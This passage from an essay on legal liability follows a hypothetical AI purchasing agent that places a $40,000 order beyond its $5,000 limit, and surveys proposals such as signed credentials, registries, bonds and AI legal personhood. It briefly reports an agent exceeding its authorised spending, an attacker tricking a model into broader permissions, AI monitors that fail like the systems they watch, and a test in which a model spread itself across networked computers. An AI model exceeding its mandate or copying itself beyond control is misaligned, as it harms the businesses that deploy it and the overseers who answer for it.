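A common argument in the economics of law is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That gives them a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the expected loss.

The English case of *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893) fits this argument, although the judges did not reason in economic terms. Brewers owned a beerhouse but left its former owner in charge, with his name over the door. They forbade him to buy cigars for the business, but he bought some on credit. The seller had never heard of the brewers, but the court made them pay. The brewers could choose their manager and check his stock, while the seller had no way to discover the ban.

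For the $40,000 order, the cheapest precaution depends on what went wrong. The costs in the table are invented.

| What went wrong | What prevention would have cost | Who should bear the $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The company had no block on large orders, and the seller ships many of this size | Company: $100 for a block. Seller: $5 to confirm each of 10,000 similar orders | Deployer |
| An update switched off the spending limit for 1,000 customers | Developer: $5,000 to test the update once. Customers: $100 each, or $100,000 in total | Developer |
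| A well-tested block failed, and the order was eight times the customer's previous largest | Company: $2,000 for a second system. Seller: $5 to confirm this order | Seller |

Existing law comes close to the right answer in the first and third rows. A deployer is generally liable for what its software does, but a seller who ignores an obvious warning can lose under the rules on apparent authority or mistake. The law does worse in the second row. The company has to pay the seller, and a $2,400 liability cap limits the developer's share to a fifth of the loss it could have prevented. The developer may still test its updates to keep its customers, but the law gives it little additional reason to do so.

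Courts rarely have figures like these, and businesses need to know in advance who will pay so that they can buy insurance. A fixed rule with an exception is therefore more practical than a calculation in every case. The deployer could pay unless the seller had good reason to notice the problem, and the developer could reimburse the deployer when a spending limit the developer sold did not work. UNCITRAL's optional exception resembles the first part of this rule, although it also depends on whether the deployer could have expected the order. The reimbursement would require legislation that overrides liability caps, or customers with enough bargaining power to refuse them.

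### Kolt's criteria for dividing liability

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and economics to identify problems with AI agents, and does not propose that courts apply agency law to them directly. He doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on software:

- **Incentives.** A commission motivates a salesperson who wants money, but an AI agent doesn't want money by default. Training it to value its own money could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. The problem is also often a lack of ability, as when a customer service agent faces an unfamiliar question and gets the answer wrong.
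- **Monitoring.** People can't follow an agent that makes thousands of quick decisions, and close supervision would defeat the purpose of using one. A second AI system can watch the first, but it can fail in similar ways.
- **Enforcement.** Fines and prison don't deter software. Switching an agent off may be expensive for a business that depends on it.

These doubts concern penalties aimed at the software. Liability could still influence the company, which would rather spend $100 on a block than lose $12,000. Kolt accepts this and would make the people and companies behind an agent liable.

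Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the safety test results, who could change the agent, and who had the money and expertise to prevent or repair harm. He prefers this to basing liability on how much control a party exercised, which could let an operator escape liability by failing to control its agent. He also supports identifiers for AI agents and logs of what they do.

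For the $40,000 order, the logs would make the facts easier to prove, and Kolt's criteria could move some of the $12,000 from the company to the developer. Neither would block the order. Kolt also discusses an idea that might block it, which is for developers to train agents to be less certain about what their users want, so that they ask more often.

The main objection to the criteria is that they can point to different parties as liable. If the company could have stopped the order for $100 but the developer is a thousand times richer, making the developer pay would leave the company with no reason to spend the $100. The ability to prevent the harm should therefore come first. Resources matter most when the party that should have prevented the harm can't afford to pay for it.

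### Credentials that outsiders can check

A deployer can write a spending limit into an AI agent's prompt, but the seller never sees the prompt. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the agent a digitally signed credential that it can show to outsiders. The credential would be built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. Linked tokens would identify the user and the agent, and record what the user allows the agent to do.

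For a purchasing limit, the process would work as follows:

1. A manager writes, "Order stock, but never spend more than $5,000 at once."
2. A language model turns this into a rule that ordinary software can enforce.
3. The manager checks the rule and approves it.
4. The agent presents its credential to the seller, whose system compares each order with the rule.

The fourth step should stop the $40,000 order, so nobody loses the $12,000. A seller that accepted the order anyway could hardly claim apparent authority, even if the company had paid for earlier orders of that size. The credential might also help the company if the court treats its software as a tool. South and colleagues compare the credential to a security procedure agreed under UETA, and a seller that skipped such a check might be unable to enforce the order.

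The credential can also hurt the company. Suppose the language model turns the manager's instruction into a $5,000 limit per item, and the manager doesn't notice. An order for eight items at $5,000 each would pass the seller's check. The seller would have signed proof that the company had approved such orders, and the company would bear the $12,000. South and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss subtle errors like this, especially in long sets of rules, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing broader permissions than the user intended.

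Another objection is that the deployer depends on the seller to enforce the rule. A seller whose system can't read the credential doesn't learn the limit from it, so existing law still determines who pays. That may change if credentials become common, because a seller who ships $40,000 worth of goods to an AI agent that has no credential will find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

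### Wu's presumption of authorisation

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) makes a proposal about access to websites under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly. Wu thinks this distinction won't last, because developers increasingly run AI agents on their own computers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer.

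Wu proposes that courts should presume a developer whose agent follows a user's directions shares that user's permission to enter a website. The website could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the developer's own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. One objection is that the website can't see what the user asked for. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain other evidence in litigation. It can also suspend accounts, block automated traffic or sue for breach of contract.

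The presumption would not prevent the $40,000 order or decide who bears the loss, because the seller willingly let the agent in. A seller might still argue that an agent presumed to have its user's permission to enter should also be presumed to have permission to buy. Wu's reasoning gives this argument little support because it treats the agent's rights as narrower than the user's and limited to the task.

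Extending the presumption to purchases would also achieve less than it seems. The company would have to prove the $5,000 limit, but it already holds the records. If proving a private limit were enough to rebut the presumption, the seller would still often lose. Otherwise, the presumption would just be a rule attributing the order to the company.

Wu's distinction could be more useful in a dispute between the company and the developer. Suppose the agent ordered too much because the developer earned a 5% commission on the sale, or $2,000. The company could argue that the developer had used the agent to serve the developer's own interests, which is a more serious complaint than one about an ordinary malfunction.

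### A registry that ties each agent to a person

If a seller can't find an agent's deployer, it can't collect from them. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that abandoned AI agents could become like space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". In *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, Natasha Blycha and colleagues propose a registry to deal with this. They compare it to the registers for companies, vehicles and ships, which don't prevent every accident but do identify who is responsible.

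Blycha and colleagues are concerned about two situations. In the first, a known deployer may deny responsibility for conduct it did not foresee. In the second, the deployer may have died, dissolved or hidden its identity. Software that copies itself would make the second problem worse. They cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into.

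Under the proposed system, a company would register its purchasing agent and attach a mandate that people and software can both read. The public record would not name the company, but the registrar would know its identity. Before each purchase, a software checkpoint would check the order against the mandate, then allow the order, block it or refer it to a responsible person. The seller's system would check the agent's registration and authority, and refuse unregistered agents. Both sides would keep signed records.

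The checkpoint should refer the $40,000 order to a manager, who would cancel it. If the order got through, registration alone would not change who bears the $12,000 loss, though the parties could attach a contract that divides such losses. Identification would add little here because the seller already knows which company placed the order. It would help more if the agent's company had dissolved the year before.

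*Law at the Speed of AI* also argues that a recorded mandate would stop a deployer in a dispute with a business partner from denying that it had contemplated what its agent did. This is doubtful for the $40,000 order, because a mandate with a $5,000 limit supports the company's claim that it did not expect a much larger purchase.

The main objection is that the system controls only those who join it. A careless deployer can stay outside until enough businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Ordinary law also still governs harm to strangers, so the fishmonger whose fish spoiled would gain at most better evidence. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm registration prevents but have not yet reported the results.

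Kevin Werbach proposes a scheme with three levels of registration for AI agents. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The standard level records the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, its access to data and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. The full level adds a procedure for disputes and a surety bond, which guarantees payment up to a set amount.

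Unlike a registry alone, a bond can change who bears the loss. If the company became insolvent after ordering the goods, a $15,000 bond covering its contracts would still pay the seller its $12,000. But if the legal protection offered to deployers as an incentive to register were a low cap on liability, the people harmed by AI agents would bear any losses above the cap.

### Making the AI agent a legal person

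A legislature could give AI agents limited legal personality, so that they could own assets and appear in court, as companies can. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes legal personality as a bundle of rights, duties and liabilities that lawmakers can combine for a particular purpose, whether or not the software is conscious. It quotes Hadfield and Koh's suggestion that AI agents could "sue and be sued" in their own names.

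*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would create and own but AI would run. One A-corp could include many models, copies and subagents. A seller would then deal with a single lasting entity with identifiable owners, and would not need to work out which piece of software had placed an order.

The effect on the $40,000 order depends on whose contract it is. Suppose the AI agent is a legal person with $15,000 of its own, and it orders goods in the company's name without authority. With no human clerk to sue, the seller could instead sue the agent for breach of the warranty of authority and recover its $12,000 loss, but only while the agent's money lasted. Three such orders would cause $36,000 in losses and leave the sellers $21,000 short.

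Legal personality can leave the seller worse off. Suppose the company owns an A-corp that buys the goods in its own name for $12,000 but has only $5,000. The seller collects $5,000 and loses the other $7,000, because the company normally loses no more than it put into the A-corp. If the company had used the same software directly and a court had treated the software as a tool, the company would have owed the full $12,000.

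*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) makes a similar objection. Limited liability already encourages companies to take risks at other people's expense, and a company's decisions can at least be traced to human beings. AI agents also don't need legal personality to take part in commerce, since they already negotiate and trade on behalf of people.

The seller benefits from having money available to pay claims, not from the agent's legal status. A legislature could require deployers to buy insurance or post a bond, much as it requires drivers to insure their cars, without making the software a legal person. The premiums would also encourage deployers to choose safer agents, if insurers could tell which ones were safer.

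Some American legislators want to bar AI from legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws that do so in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022.

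*States rush to deny AI personhood*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that one reason for these bills is concern that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility. That concern is justified if an agent has little money, but much less so if the law requires full insurance. Articles in The Regulatory Review and AI Frontiers both call the bans premature.

A ban on AI personhood would not change who bears the $12,000, because AI agents are not legal persons now. It also might not stop A-corps. According to its summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood", but in an A-corp the legal person is arguably the corporation, not the AI system that runs it. A company can already limit its losses by putting its purchasing software in a subsidiary with little money, and a ban would not prevent that.
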